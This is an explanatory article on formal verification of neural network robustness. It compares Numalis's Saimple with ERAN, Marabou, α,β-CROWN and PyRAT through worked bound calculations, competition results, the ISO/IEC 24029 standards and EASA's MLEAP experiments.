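# Numalis's formal verification of neural networks compared with ERAN, Marabou and α,β-CROWN

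## What does Numalis try to prove about a neural network, and how?

Formal verification of a neural network proves mathematically that the trained network behaves as required on every input in a stated set, including untested ones. Numalis, a company in Montpellier, France, sells a verification program called Saimple. University groups have written others, including ERAN, Marabou and α,β-CROWN. All four programs, known as verifiers, try to prove or refute a stated property of a trained network, most often that a small change to the input leaves the network's decision unchanged.

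Networks often lack that property. An image classifier can label a photograph correctly but mislabel a copy whose pixels differ too little for a person to notice. Researchers call such copies adversarial examples. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman et al., 2018) notes that attackers can use them in the physical world and against networks whose internals they cannot see. Sensor noise, blur or different lighting can also change a network's decision without an attacker.

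Engineers usually check a network's robustness by adding noise to test images and seeing whether its answers change. EASA's *MLEAP final deliverable*, the report of a 2022–2024 research project on machine learning for the EU aviation safety agency, warns that this relies partly on chance, because engineers can generate and test only so many variants. For example, if each of the 784 pixels in a 28-by-28 greyscale image can stay the same or move one grey level up or down, there are 3^784 variants (roughly 10^374), far too many to test.

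### Local robustness, soundness and completeness

A proof needs an exact statement. A network f is locally robust at an input x, for perturbations up to size δ, if:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ, f(x′) has the same class as f(x).

The double bars measure distance, commonly as the largest change to any single input value, so δ = 0.01 lets every pixel change by up to 0.01 at the same time. A classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest, so the statement can also be written in terms of a margin, which is the chosen class's score minus a rival's. The margin over every rival must stay positive for every x′. Most of a verifier's computation goes into finding a lower bound on that margin.

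The definition covers one input x and its neighbours, and it does not require the predicted class to be correct. A network that classifies an image of a runway as a road, and gives the same answer for every neighbouring image, is locally robust at that image. The ISO/IEC 24029 standards on neural network robustness call a closely related property stability.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property holds. Soundness makes a verifier's proofs trustworthy, but it is easy to achieve on its own, since a program that answered "unknown" to every question would be sound. Sound verifiers differ in how many true properties they prove and how quickly.

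### Abstract interpretation

Numalis relies on abstract interpretation, which analyses a program's behaviour on a whole set of inputs at once. Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced it in 1977 for ordinary software, and engineers have since used it on embedded code in aircraft, cars and spacecraft. Gehr and colleagues applied it to neural networks with AI2, which they presented as the first sound and scalable analyser for deep networks.

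The procedure starts with the region containing every version of an input that the allowed perturbation can produce. The verifier encloses this region in a shape simple enough to compute with. The kind of shape is called the abstract domain. Intervals give boxes, while zonotopes (symmetric, many-sided bodies) and polyhedra can fit the region more closely but require more computation. The verifier then applies each layer of the network to the shape, which gives a new shape containing everything the layer could produce. If the exact result is not a shape of the permitted kind, the verifier uses a somewhat larger shape that is.

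The final shape is an over-approximation, which means it contains every output the network can reach from the region and possibly some it cannot. If one class has the highest score everywhere in that shape, the decision holds for all the disturbed inputs.

The verifier is sound if it obeys a containment rule. Let γ(a) be the set of values that a shape a stands for, F the function a layer computes, and F♯ the verifier's version of it. The rule is F(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(F♯(a)) for every shape a, which means that the computed shape must contain every output the layer can produce from the values in γ(a). If each layer obeys the rule, so does the whole network, however deep it is. The tool's developers therefore need to prove the rule only once for each type of layer, and the proof holds for every network built from those types.

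The calculation for intervals is short. Suppose a neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, and each input lies in a known range. The smallest sum comes from taking the low end of an input's range where the weight is positive and the high end where it is negative. The largest sum comes from the opposite ends. A ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, turns the range [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

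Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each anywhere in [−1, 1], and two neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)  
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Suppose the decision holds as long as the margin 3.5 − h₁ − h₂ is positive. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie in [−2, 2], so after the ReLU, h₁ and h₂ each lie in [0, 2]. The lowest margin consistent with those ranges is 3.5 − 2 − 2 = −0.5, so the proof fails.

The decision is nevertheless safe. When both neurons are active, their sum is (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which never exceeds 2. When only one is active, the sum cannot exceed 2 either. The true minimum of the margin is therefore 1.5. A margin of −0.5 would need both neurons to equal 2, which happens only at x₁ = 2, outside the permitted range. Intervals keep a separate range for each neuron and do not record that both depend on the same two inputs.

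If the inputs lie in [−r, r], the interval bound on the margin is 3.5 − 4r, while the true minimum is 3.5 − 2r. Intervals can therefore prove the decision for any r below 0.875, but it actually holds for any r below 1.75, twice that limit. In a deep network, the imprecision from one layer carries into the next. According to EASA's MLEAP report, intervals can give an answer within seconds but are often too imprecise to prove the property, whereas the most precise methods do not scale to large models.

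A network that fails this kind of check may therefore still satisfy the property, according to *VeriFlow* (2024). The paper adds that abstract interpretation frameworks do not return a counterexample, meaning an actual disturbed input that changes the decision. Getting a definite answer requires using a more precise domain or dividing the problem into cases.

### Numalis and Saimple

Numalis says Arnault Ioualalen founded it in 2015 with Matthieu Martel, his PhD supervisor, to turn Ioualalen's doctoral work into a product that would make critical avionics code more accurate. (An older company page mentions three co-founders.) Computers round the numbers they store, and small errors can build up. Numalis cites the American Patriot missile that went 600 metres off course in 1991 because of a minor clock error, after which 28 soldiers died. Abstract interpretation can bound such errors over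 every possible run of a program. It can also bound a neural network's outputs over every perturbed input.

The French defence ministry paid for much of Numalis's early work on AI. The first neural network project listed in Numalis's *Projects Consortium* is CALVINN, which ran from 2018 to 2020 and aimed to define the first tools for analysing neural networks with formal methods. The ministry's procurement agency, the DGA, funded it, and Thales, Safran, Renault and the missile maker MBDA took part. The DGA also sponsored a 2019–2020 project in which Numalis and the French testing laboratory LNE studied how resistance to noise relates to accuracy in networks that segment satellite images.

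Numalis is still a small company, with 23 full-time equivalent staff, three-quarters of them engineers or PhDs, according to an undated Numalis slide deck that lists a project begun in late 2024. It has raised 5 million euros from investors including MBDA, Safran's venture arm and a fund of the armed forces ministry, so some of the industrial partners that use or sponsor its work also own part of it. Business France's *Numalis*, a June 2026 trade-fair listing, names two products, Saimple and AICET. AICET certifies employees' competence in AI and does not verify networks.

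Saimple is a static analyser, a program that analyses a model's structure and weights without relying on trial runs. Customers can use it online or install it on their own machines, and Numalis' *Saimple, Static Analyzer for AI Validation* advertises an interface for adding it to automated development pipelines. The fullest technical description is in EASA's MLEAP report. Numalis carried out that project with Airbus Protect and LNE, so the description is about as good evidence as the company's own.

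At the time of that report, Saimple handled convolutional, residual and recurrent networks, and its support for object detectors was still in beta. It could read most networks in ONNX, a standard exchange format, but not those with custom layers. It also analysed support vector machines, an older kind of classifier that few other verifiers accept. In its later slide deck, Numalis lists object detectors without the beta label, adds decision trees and random forests, and describes language processing as continuing research.

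The deck illustrates a check with an image of a runway seen from an aircraft. The user chooses a type of noise and its intensity. Saimple builds a shape that contains every version of the image this noise could produce, then passes it through the network's layers to obtain an over-approximation of the possible outputs. The result is either "guaranteed to classify as runway" or "not guaranteed", which means that the classification is unproved but not necessarily unsafe.

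Users can also supply their own perturbations. Numalis' *Neural network validation* says that few experts can model realistic disturbances mathematically, and that customers can instead define noise with the usual noise-generating software libraries. The page also recommends comparing versions of a network, so that a developer notices when retraining has made it less robust.

Saimple displays results for a whole validation dataset as a robustness map, which colours each data point from blue (stable) to yellow (unstable). A user can select a point to see its details. One example in the deck has the label 0 and a "delta max" of 0.00225, presumably the largest perturbation for which the proof succeeded. If so, a yellow point may reflect a coarse domain more than a fragile network. In the worked example above, an analyst using intervals would report a maximum of 0.875 for a network whose true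 limit is 1.75.

### What Numalis has not disclosed

Numalis has not published how coarse Saimple's domains are. According to EASA's MLEAP report, the tool uses several proprietary abstract domains developed by Numalis, and the report's only reference for them is Saimple's website. Without the domains' definitions, an outsider cannot check the containment rule layer by layer. A customer could look for false proofs by running Saimple on small networks for which a complete verifier has already found the answer. A false proof would show that the tool is unsound, but this test could not prove that it is sound.

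Numalis counts more than 40 scientific articles as its own, so parts of its method may be published. The founders' paper on neural networks, *Neural Network Precision Tuning* (Ioualalen and Martel, 2019), is about how precisely each neuron needs to compute. The aim is to save resources, especially in embedded systems, though lowering the precision generally makes a network's answers worse. The paper does not cover which shapes Saimple uses to enclose a perturbed image.

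Not all comparable tools keep their methods secret. PyRAT, from the French research organisation CEA, also uses abstract interpretation and is also proprietary according to the MLEAP team, but *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024) describes the abstractions it uses.

Saimple's method for assessing relevance, meaning which inputs drove a decision, is just as hard to examine. Established explanation methods such as SHAP and LIME work on one data point at a time. Many others use the gradient, which measures how fast an output changes as each input changes. Numalis extends the gradient to a region of the input space with what it calls an abstract gradient, which encloses every value the gradient can take in that region and so bounds each input's influence on each output.

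In the small network above, for example, the slope of the margin with respect to x₁ lies between −2 and 0 across the whole box, so raising x₁ never increases the margin. The slope with respect to x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so raising x₂ can increase or decrease the margin. It is unknown whether Numalis computes its bounds this way.

Numalis developed the abstract gradient in 2021 and 2022 in a project for the European Space Agency on AI for spacecraft guidance. The MLEAP team still listed the work as unpublished. The project's public summary, *Executive Summary Report* (Zenati, 2023), names abstract gradients as Numalis's approach to explanation and "abstract boundaries" as its approach to verification. It reports that the consortium prepared crater images and a simulated Mars landing as test cases, but it defines neither method and gives no measured results.

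User-defined noise also raises a question about soundness, because a proof needs a shape that contains every picture the noise could produce, and a noise library produces only individual disturbed pictures. A brightness shift is easy to enclose because one number moves all the pixels together. For a complicated blur or simulated fog, a shape fitted around a few thousand samples could miss some cases, and the proof would then cover less than the user believes. Numalis does not explain in its product pages how Saimple gets from samples to a shape.

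Those pages also don't state whether Saimple's proofs account for rounding in the computer's own arithmetic. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, which introduced the published zonotope method DeepZ, explicitly guarantees that its proofs do. Numalis is well placed to offer the same guarantee, given its founders' background. It has also worked on the related problem of keeping a trained network robust when moving it to embedded chips with coarser arithmetic, in a regional project that it dates to 2023–2024.

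## How do the academic verifiers differ from Saimple, and how far does each scale?

ERAN, Marabou and α,β-CROWN use published algorithms, so a reader can work through each by hand on the two-neuron network from the previous section. The network's inputs x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1], its neurons are h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and its decision holds as long as the margin 3.5 − h₁ − h₂ is positive. Interval arithmetic gave a lower bound of −0.5 on the margin, although the true minimum is 1.5.

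### ERAN and linear bounds

ERAN, from ETH Zurich, uses abstract interpretation as Saimple does, but its abstract domains are public. The best known are DeepZ, which uses zonotopes, and DeepPoly, which Gagandeep Singh and colleagues published in 2019. Both bound a neuron's output with linear functions of its input, whereas intervals give only a minimum and a maximum.

In the example, the value z entering each ReLU lies in [−2, 2]. On that range the ReLU never rises above the straight line that joins its two endpoints, so:

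ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 2)/2

Applying this to both neurons and adding the results gives:

h₁ + h₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The margin is at least 0.5, so the proof succeeds. The x₂ terms cancel because linear bounds, unlike intervals, express both neurons in terms of the same inputs. For inputs in [−r, r], the lower bound on the margin becomes 3.5 − 3r, which proves the decision for any r below about 1.17. Intervals prove it only for r below 0.875, and the true limit is 1.75.

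DeepZ and DeepPoly share this upper line, but DeepZ's lower line is z/2, parallel to the upper one, while DeepPoly's is either 0 or z. Neither choice is always better. The minimum of h₁ is 0, which DeepPoly finds with the line 0, while DeepZ gives −1. The minimum of h₁ − (x₁ + x₂)/2 is also 0, but here DeepZ finds it and DeepPoly gives −1.

### Marabou, α,β-CROWN and case splitting

With a lower constant, the margin becomes 2.5 − h₁ − h₂. Its true minimum is 0.5, so the decision still holds, but the linear bound gives 2.5 − 3 = −0.5 and the proof fails.

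Splitting into cases solves this. A ReLU is either on, when it passes its input through, or off, when it returns zero. Once a verifier fixes the state of every ReLU, the network is linear and easy to bound:

- Both on: h₁ + h₂ = 2x₁ ≤ 2
- Only h₁ on: h₁ + h₂ = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2
- Only h₂ on: h₁ + h₂ = x₁ − x₂ ≤ 2
- Both off: h₁ + h₂ = 0

The margin is at least 0.5 in every case, which proves the decision.

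Marabou is designed to avoid listing all the cases. It grew out of Reluplex, a 2017 program by Guy Katz and colleagues, and belongs to a family of logic-based programs called SMT solvers. It searches for a counterexample, which here is an input in the permitted range for which h₁ + h₂ ≥ 2.5. It starts with the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear constraints, and at first leaves out the exact relation between a ReLU's input and output. Simplex might return x₁ = x₂ = 0, h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 0.5. Those values satisfy the linear constraints, but the network's actual value of h₁ at that input is 0.

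Marabou then tries to repair the mismatch by changing h₁ or the value that feeds it. It splits a ReLU into its on and off cases only if repairs keep failing. If a proposal satisfies every ReLU, it is a real counterexample. If every case is impossible, the property holds. Marabou is therefore complete for ReLU networks, given enough time.

α,β-CROWN, whose main developers are at the University of Illinois, starts from linear bounds like DeepPoly's and improves them. The α stands for the slope of the lower line. For any α between 0 and 1, ReLU(z) ≥ αz, so the program can choose whichever slope gives the best final bound. For h₁ − (x₁ + x₂)/2, slopes of 0 and 1 both give −1, while a slope of ½ gives the exact answer, 0. α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes of all the neurons together by gradient ascent, which repeatedly nudges them in the direction that raises the bound. A poor choice costs precision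 but not soundness, since every permitted slope gives a valid bound.

If the bounds still fail, α,β-CROWN uses branch and bound, splitting one ReLU at a time and recomputing the bounds. With the constant at 2.5, suppose it splits h₁ first. In the off case, the linear bound on h₂ gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2, so that case needs no further work. The on case still gives a bound of −0.5, so the program splits h₂ there, and both halves pass, leaving three final cases instead of four. In a large network, stopping early can save many cases.

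β lets α,β-CROWN use the constraint that each split adds. When h₁ is off, the inputs satisfy x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, but a method that bounds the margin over the whole box cannot use this directly. α,β-CROWN therefore adds β(x₁ + x₂) to the margin, with β ≥ 0, and minimises the sum over the box. The added term is never positive when h₁ is off, so the minimum is still a valid lower bound for that case, and a well-chosen β can make it tighter. The small example does not need this term, because β = 0 is enough to prove it.

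This arithmetic suits graphics processors (GPUs), which can bound many cases at once. The best tools seem to be converging on linear bounds, branch and bound, and GPUs, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues' report on the yearly contest between verifiers, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025).

Among the tools with public test results, CEA's PyRAT is the most similar to Saimple. It works mainly with zonotopes but, unlike a pure abstract interpreter, it also splits the problem into cases. It splits ReLUs on large ReLU networks and can split the input range on small ones.

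For the margin 2.5 − h₁ − h₂, cutting the range of x₁ at zero raises the lower bound to 1.17 in the lower half and −0.17 in the upper half. The upper half needs more cuts because its bound is still negative. Cutting input ranges works well for a network with five inputs but quickly becomes impractical for an image with thousands.

### Why exact answers are expensive

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. This means a proposed counterexample is easy to check, but no known algorithm can quickly decide in every case whether one exists.

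One such problem, 3-SAT, is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of three-part conditions. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester turned 3-SAT problems into a set of test networks called SAT ReLU. Part of each network evaluates the conditions, and the rest rejects any input other than 0 or 1. This check can be built with a ReLU because x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. A verifier that could quickly settle every question about such networks could therefore quickly solve every 3-SAT problem.

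Undecided ReLUs, which could be on or off for different inputs in the region, make verification slow. Each one can double the number of cases, so 30 can produce more than a billion. A ReLU whose input stays positive or stays negative across the region adds none. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen used this to build a benchmark called Relusplitter, which makes a network harder to verify by rewriting it to compute the same function with more undecided ReLUs.

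### How large a network can each tool handle?

A tool comparison in the MLEAP Consortium's report reportedly rates Saimple and PyRAT as able to handle the largest networks, with tens of millions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). The comparison apparently relies on documentation and general knowledge rather than a common test. Numalis's founder, Ioualalen, is one of the report's named authors, so the rating is weak evidence about Saimple.

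VNN-COMP provides better evidence about the tools entered in it. Teams tune their own tools, and the organisers run every entry with time limits on cloud machines of equal cost. A correct proof or valid counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and an "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing. The top tool on each benchmark then gets a score of 100, and the other tools' scores are scaled in proportion.

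α,β-CROWN won in 2025, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. It won again in July 2026, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. PyRAT came third out of 13 tools, with 79%. Second place, with 92%, went to Vibecheck, which two people at Stony Brook University built in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code. Vibecheck combines mostly known techniques, so the published literature is now enough to build a near-leading verifier quickly.

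Saimple, ERAN and Marabou are missing from the rankings in both years. ERAN and Marabou competed in 2021, and *vnncomp2021 results* shows a hard problem on which both ran out of time while α,β-CROWN finished in about a minute. One problem is not enough to rank the tools fairly, and ERAN and Marabou may have changed since. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* found that leading verifiers often solve different problems and that none is consistently ahead, so a user with a hard problem may do best by trying several.

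The table gives the share of problems that α,β-CROWN and PyRAT solved on six benchmarks, counting both proofs and counterexamples. The problems change somewhat between years, so small differences mean little.

| Benchmark | Parameters | α,β-CROWN, 2025 | α,β-CROWN, 2026 | PyRAT, 2025 | PyRAT, 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% |
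| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 62.5% | 61.5% | 41.5% | 35.0% |
| NN4Sys (databases and video streaming) | 33,000–37 million | 100% | 100% | 20.6% | 84.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (small images) | 2.5–3.8 million | 64.5% | 80.0% | 43.0% | 59.5% |
| TinyImageNet (small images) | 3.6 million | 87.5% | 88.5% | 51.5% | 55.0% |
| VGG16 (full-size images) | 138 million | 100% | 100% | 77.8% | 83.3% |

PyRAT's large improvement on NN4Sys may be partly due to hardware, since its team switched from a machine without a GPU to one with a GPU in 2026.

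The table also shows that parameter count is a poor measure of scale. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems on VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, but fewer than two-thirds of the problems on vision transformers with under 80,000 parameters. Transformers combine their inputs through operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU.

The results also depend on which problems are chosen. Some VGG16 problems allow changes to a single pixel, while others allow changes to all 150,528 input values. For the transformers, the α,β-CROWN team had removed problems that a simple linear method could prove and those for which an attack found a counterexample. This left mostly hard problems, which partly explains the gap. The team also proposed seven of the 25 benchmarks in 2025, which may favour its tool, although it made several of them harder for methods like its own.

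If Saimple's limit is "several dozen million parameters", then α,β-CROWN and PyRAT have both produced proofs on a larger network. A tool that only has to pass one shape through a network can often process a very large one, so a harder test is how often the resulting bounds are tight enough to prove anything.

Even the best verifiers can fail on networks trained to be easy to verify. Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness problems from six such image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. It left 5% of the problems unsolved overall, and 14% for the hardest classifier. The classifiers took small images, and the problems allowed brightness changes of at most 8 grey levels out of 255.

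SuperSimple, a deliberately basic 2026 entry, gives some idea of what a verifier can achieve without splitting. It looks for counterexamples, then tries linear bounds once, with and without tuned slopes. It proved 544 properties in the main track, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. Splitting does not explain the whole difference, because SuperSimple ran without a GPU and did not score on every benchmark. If Saimple relies on abstraction alone, PyRAT's scores could overstate what Saimple can prove, although its undisclosed domains might be tighter than SuperSimple's.

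Industrial users can already use some of the open methods from familiar software. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows how to run the VNN-COMP winner from MATLAB, as part of a longer worked example on collision avoidance.

### False proofs

A mathematically sound method can still give a false proof if the program has a bug or ignores rounding. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, for example, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million. If a verifier computes a lowest margin of 0.0000001, the true value could be slightly negative. A verifier can avoid this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, though this makes it somewhat slower and less precise.

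DeepZ accounts for rounding in this way. PyRAT's developers promise the same, but their 2026 description limits the promise to runs on CPUs, not GPUs. α,β-CROWN can run with 32-bit or 64-bit numbers. Using 64-bit numbers reduces rounding errors but does not by itself guarantee that a bound is valid.

Rounding also affects counterexamples. In 2025 the organisers found that the same input could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another, so they scored the contest twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of one millionth. PyRAT had no wrong answers under strict scoring and two with the tolerance. PyRAT may still have been right in those two cases, because a counterexample that works only with a tolerance may not violate the original property.

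In 2026 the organisers stopped counting such borderline cases against another tool's proof. They also note that their own reference run uses rounded arithmetic, so no check of this kind is independent of the software and hardware.

Rounding is less likely to explain other conflicts. The α,β-CROWN team designed SoundnessBench to contain counterexamples that ordinary attacks miss. All 50 problems in the 2025 version had one, so any reported proof was probably the result of a bug. NeuralSAT reported 12 proofs and CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, reported 18. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but its own team had designed the test.

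On CIFAR-100 that year, NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, reported proofs for 190 of 200 problems. α,β-CROWN had counterexamples for 29 of the 200, so the two tools disagreed on at least 19. NNV ranked first on that benchmark under the strict check, but the lenient check counted exactly 19 of its proofs as wrong. This may be because NNV includes a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

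In 2026 a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The benchmark contains few or no problems with known counterexamples, so it cannot show whether ACT's extra proofs are false. ACT received penalties for wrong answers on two other benchmarks, which is a reason for caution, but these may not be for false proofs because the organisers also counted invalid counterexamples as wrong answers.

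A longer-term remedy is for verifiers to produce proofs that a much smaller program can check. When both ReLUs are on, the proof would be two facts, h₁ + h₂ = 2x₁ and x₁ ≤ 1, which together rule out h₁ + h₂ ≥ 2.5. Researchers have added proof production to Marabou and NeuralSAT, and the VNN-COMP organisers hope to require it eventually. A buyer could then trust a result without trusting, or even seeing, the program that found it, which would be especially useful for a closed tool such as Saimple.

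No public test shows how often, if ever, Saimple reports a false proof. A customer could test it on networks with known answers, starting with SAT ReLU, which contains 50 networks with a counterexample and 50 without. The networks are free to download in ONNX, although someone might have to translate the properties for Saimple. Any "guaranteed" result on the first 50 would be an error, and the other 50 would show how much Saimple can prove. PyRAT proved 9 of those 50 in 2025 and 39 in 2026.

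## What is a robustness proof worth to a certifier?

A certifier, such as an aviation authority, decides whether a product is safe enough to approve. For a neural network, it needs a stated requirement and an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the system should work. It also needs evidence it can check and a reason to trust the tools that produced it.

A local robustness proof is strong evidence for a narrow requirement. If a spacecraft's network must recognise craters during landing, a proof for one image does not show that the network's answer was right, or that the perturbation resembles what the camera will produce. A developer could prove robustness for a thousand images and still need other evidence that those images represent the whole operational design domain.

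Saimple's abstract domains are unpublished, so to trust the tool itself, a certifier would need private access to them or would have to rely on tests.

### What ISO/IEC 24029 asks for

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish a series, numbered 24029, on the robustness of neural networks. Numalis edited Part 2, *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), which covers formal methods. It describes how a user builds a mathematical model of the network, states the requirement mathematically, and applies a formal method to get a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive answer.

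The user must define the domain through clear attributes, such as a minimum face size of 40 by 40 pixels for a face detector. A claim of stability must also state the range of inputs, the range of outputs and the expected property. Anyone who uses stability to compare two networks must give them the same task, domain and objective.

The standard names four properties, which the two-neuron network from the previous sections can illustrate:

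- **Stability** is the extent to which the output stays the same when the inputs change. With both inputs in [−r, r], the network's decision is stable for any r below 1.75.
- **Sensitivity** is the extent to which the output varies. With both inputs in [−1, 1], the margin varies between 1.5 and 3.5. (A note to the standard's definition implies the opposite, apparently by mistake.)
- **Relevance** ranks the inputs by their influence on the output. Changing x₁ alone can move the margin by 2, while changing x₂ alone can move it by at most 1, so x₁ is more relevant.
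- **Reachability** concerns the states an AI agent can reach in its environment, such as whether a collision-avoidance system could let two aircraft come too close.

The stability clause sets no minimum perturbation size and no minimum share of successful proofs, so a developer could comply with it while proving stability only against changes too small to matter. Compliance helps a certifier understand a claim, but the certifier still has to judge whether the claim is strong enough.

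ISO/IEC also distinguish local properties from global ones, which cover all valid inputs. Global properties are easier to define when each input has a meaning, such as an aircraft's speed, than when each input is a pixel, which has no such meaning on its own.

The draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025), would address some of what local proofs leave out. It covers statistical methods, which sample a wider range of conditions but prove nothing about the cases between the samples. Developers would have to set and justify thresholds, test perturbations separately and in meaningful combinations, and keep retesting with data from actual use. The draft also covers inputs from outside the intended domain, such as Austrian German in a speech recogniser built for the German of Germany.

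Voting on that draft closed on 28 April 2026, and ISO/IEC list Part 3 as still under development.

### Numalis as editor and vendor

The standard does not require Saimple, and it covers solvers and model checking as well as abstract interpretation, so competitors' tools could also be used. But Numalis both edits the series and sells a tool for meeting it, so it could benefit if the text gave extra weight to Saimple's strengths.

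Relevance, one of the four properties in the standard, is the clearest example. The MLEAP Consortium, which included Numalis, reviewed ten verification tools and found that only Numalis's Saimple could analyse relevance formally.

The main answer to this concern is that an editor cannot approve a standard alone, because national standards bodies help draft it and vote on it. A draft needs approval from at least 75% of the members that vote, according to ISO (2025). A European standards committee collaborated on Part 2, which went through such a vote between July and October 2022.

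This makes it hard for a small company to impose a text that others oppose. It protects less well against subtler influence, such as choosing which properties to include, because few national delegates are likely to know the subject as well as the editor does. A practical test is whether users can meet the standard with other tools. They can for stability, and MLEAP's most detailed stability experiment used ERAN.

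### What the MLEAP experiments found

EASA's guidance separates a trained network's stability under normal conditions from its robustness under rare or adverse ones. ISO/IEC standards use "robustness" for both. The MLEAP team applied formal methods mainly to the first and ordinary tests to the second.

The ERAN experiment used a small network that detects craters in 32-by-32 greyscale images from the Rosetta space mission. The team modified ERAN substantially to handle custom noise and tested three kinds of perturbation: a small change to every pixel, a bright streak like those gamma radiation leaves on camera images, and a halo from light reflecting in the lens. They tested the first kind on 1,312 images and the other two on 1,228.

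| Perturbation | Size, in grey levels | Images proved stable |
|---|---:|---:|
| Every pixel, zonotopes | ±1 | 86% |
| Every pixel, polytopes | ±1 | 92% |
| Every pixel, zonotopes | ±2 | 5% |
| Every pixel, polytopes | ±2 | 12% |
| Radiation streak | 15 | 99.8% |
| Radiation streak | 135 | 81% |
| Radiation streak | 255 | 50% |
| Halo | 1 | 84% |
| Halo | 5 | 60% |
| Halo | 10 | 33% |

When the permitted change to every pixel rose from one grey level to two, almost no proofs succeeded. At two grey levels, polytopes proved robustness for at least 85 images where zonotopes failed, so the zonotopes were too imprecise for those images. For most of the others, the experiment does not show whether the proof failed because of imprecision or because a real counterexample exists. A complete verifier might have settled many of these cases, since the network is small.

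The streak results are more useful to a certifier because the perturbation comes from the operational design domain. ERAN proved robustness for half the images even when the affected pixels could take any value from black to white. But the domain allows any number of streaks anywhere in the image, and each proof covers only the pixels on a chosen line. A developer would have to repeat the proof for many positions and combinations, or find a way to cover them together.

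At full intensity, ERAN proved robustness for 68% of the images in one class and 25% in the other. The team attributed the difference to inadequate training on the weaker class, but looser bounds for that class could also contribute.

Each proof applies to one set of trained weights, so a developer who retrains a network has to redo its proofs. When the team retrained the crater network on fewer images, its accuracy swung by up to 20%, and sometimes recovered when they removed more images.

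#### The aircraft damage detector

Saimple's largest test on images was YOLOv5, a detector with more than 21 million parameters that the team trained to find damage on aircraft. To save computing time, the team replaced the network's SiLU operation with the simpler LeakyReLU. On a small test set, the change raised average precision on one type of dent from 52% to 80% and lowered it on another from 67% to 15%. Proofs about the modified network do not apply to the original.

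The team took 48 images in which the modified network had drawn 105 boxes around objects. Only 61 of the boxes had the correct class. Saimple then analysed small changes to the pixels in and around each box, taking about half an hour per analysis. With changes of about one grey level, all the boxes were stable, including the 44 with the wrong class. A certifier who saw only the stability result would not know that more than 40% of the detections were wrong.

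Saimple's bounds did give some information about doubtful detections. In one image, the score for whether a box contained an object stayed between 0.9296 and 0.9297 for a confident detection. For a doubtful one, it could range from 0.4477 to 0.4616, an interval more than 100 times as wide. The team thought such differences could help developers find weak spots, but said the pattern needed further study.

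For larger perturbations, the over-approximation was too coarse to give any meaningful result. This is the clearest published evidence of Saimple's limits.

The team therefore ran ordinary tests of the original SiLU network on 522 images, applying blur, random noise and brightness changes. The network's performance fell sharply under all three. Detection of one type of dent held up somewhat better under blur, but its precision still dropped to around 30%. A proof of robustness to a change of one grey level does not cover changes like these.

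#### Saimple's other tests

Saimple also analysed a smaller detector, a heart-rhythm classifier and a speech recogniser. Analysing the detector took 15 to 75 minutes per image, with noise confined to 1–15% of the picture. Because the network computes many boxes it never displays, the unfiltered results could fill several hundred gigabytes.

In the heart-rhythm test, at the larger of two perturbations, Saimple could not prove stability for more than two-thirds of the inputs in one class. The team examined inputs that had become unstable and found that several were mislabeled in the dataset. A failed proof can therefore help a developer find bad data, even if it is not evidence that the network is safe.

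The team described its speech recognition test as a world first. The team added small changes throughout a recording of air traffic communication and tested Wav2Vec, a network that turns speech into text. The words under study stayed stable at every noise level tested, but hardware limits stopped the team before it found a level that changed them. A few recordings cannot support a general claim about Wav2Vec.

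#### Collision avoidance

The strongest results came from ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise drones on how to avoid other aircraft. The team used nnenum, an academic verifier that can determine exactly whether each property holds. The networks take only a few bounded inputs, so a verifier can cover the whole operational design domain piece by piece without having to start from sample images.

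Nnenum proved seven of the ten properties for all the networks concerned. It found counterexamples to the other three, including 35 for one property. A counterexample is useful to a certifier because anyone can run the network on that input and check the result. However, nnenum did not show which part of the input region was safe and which was unsafe, and engineers would need to know this before adding a fallback system.

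Each counterexample is a single input, and each property concerns one piece of advice. Proving the properties does not prove that two aircraft will stay apart throughout an encounter. Proving that would require a model of how the aircraft move and respond.

#### The project's verdict

The executive summary of *MLEAP* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues) describes the scalability of formal methods as "Doable but locally". *MLEAP* recommends combining formal proofs with other evidence. The full report suggests proofs for stability under normal conditions, statistical tests for unusual conditions, and expert-designed scenarios for particularly dangerous cases.

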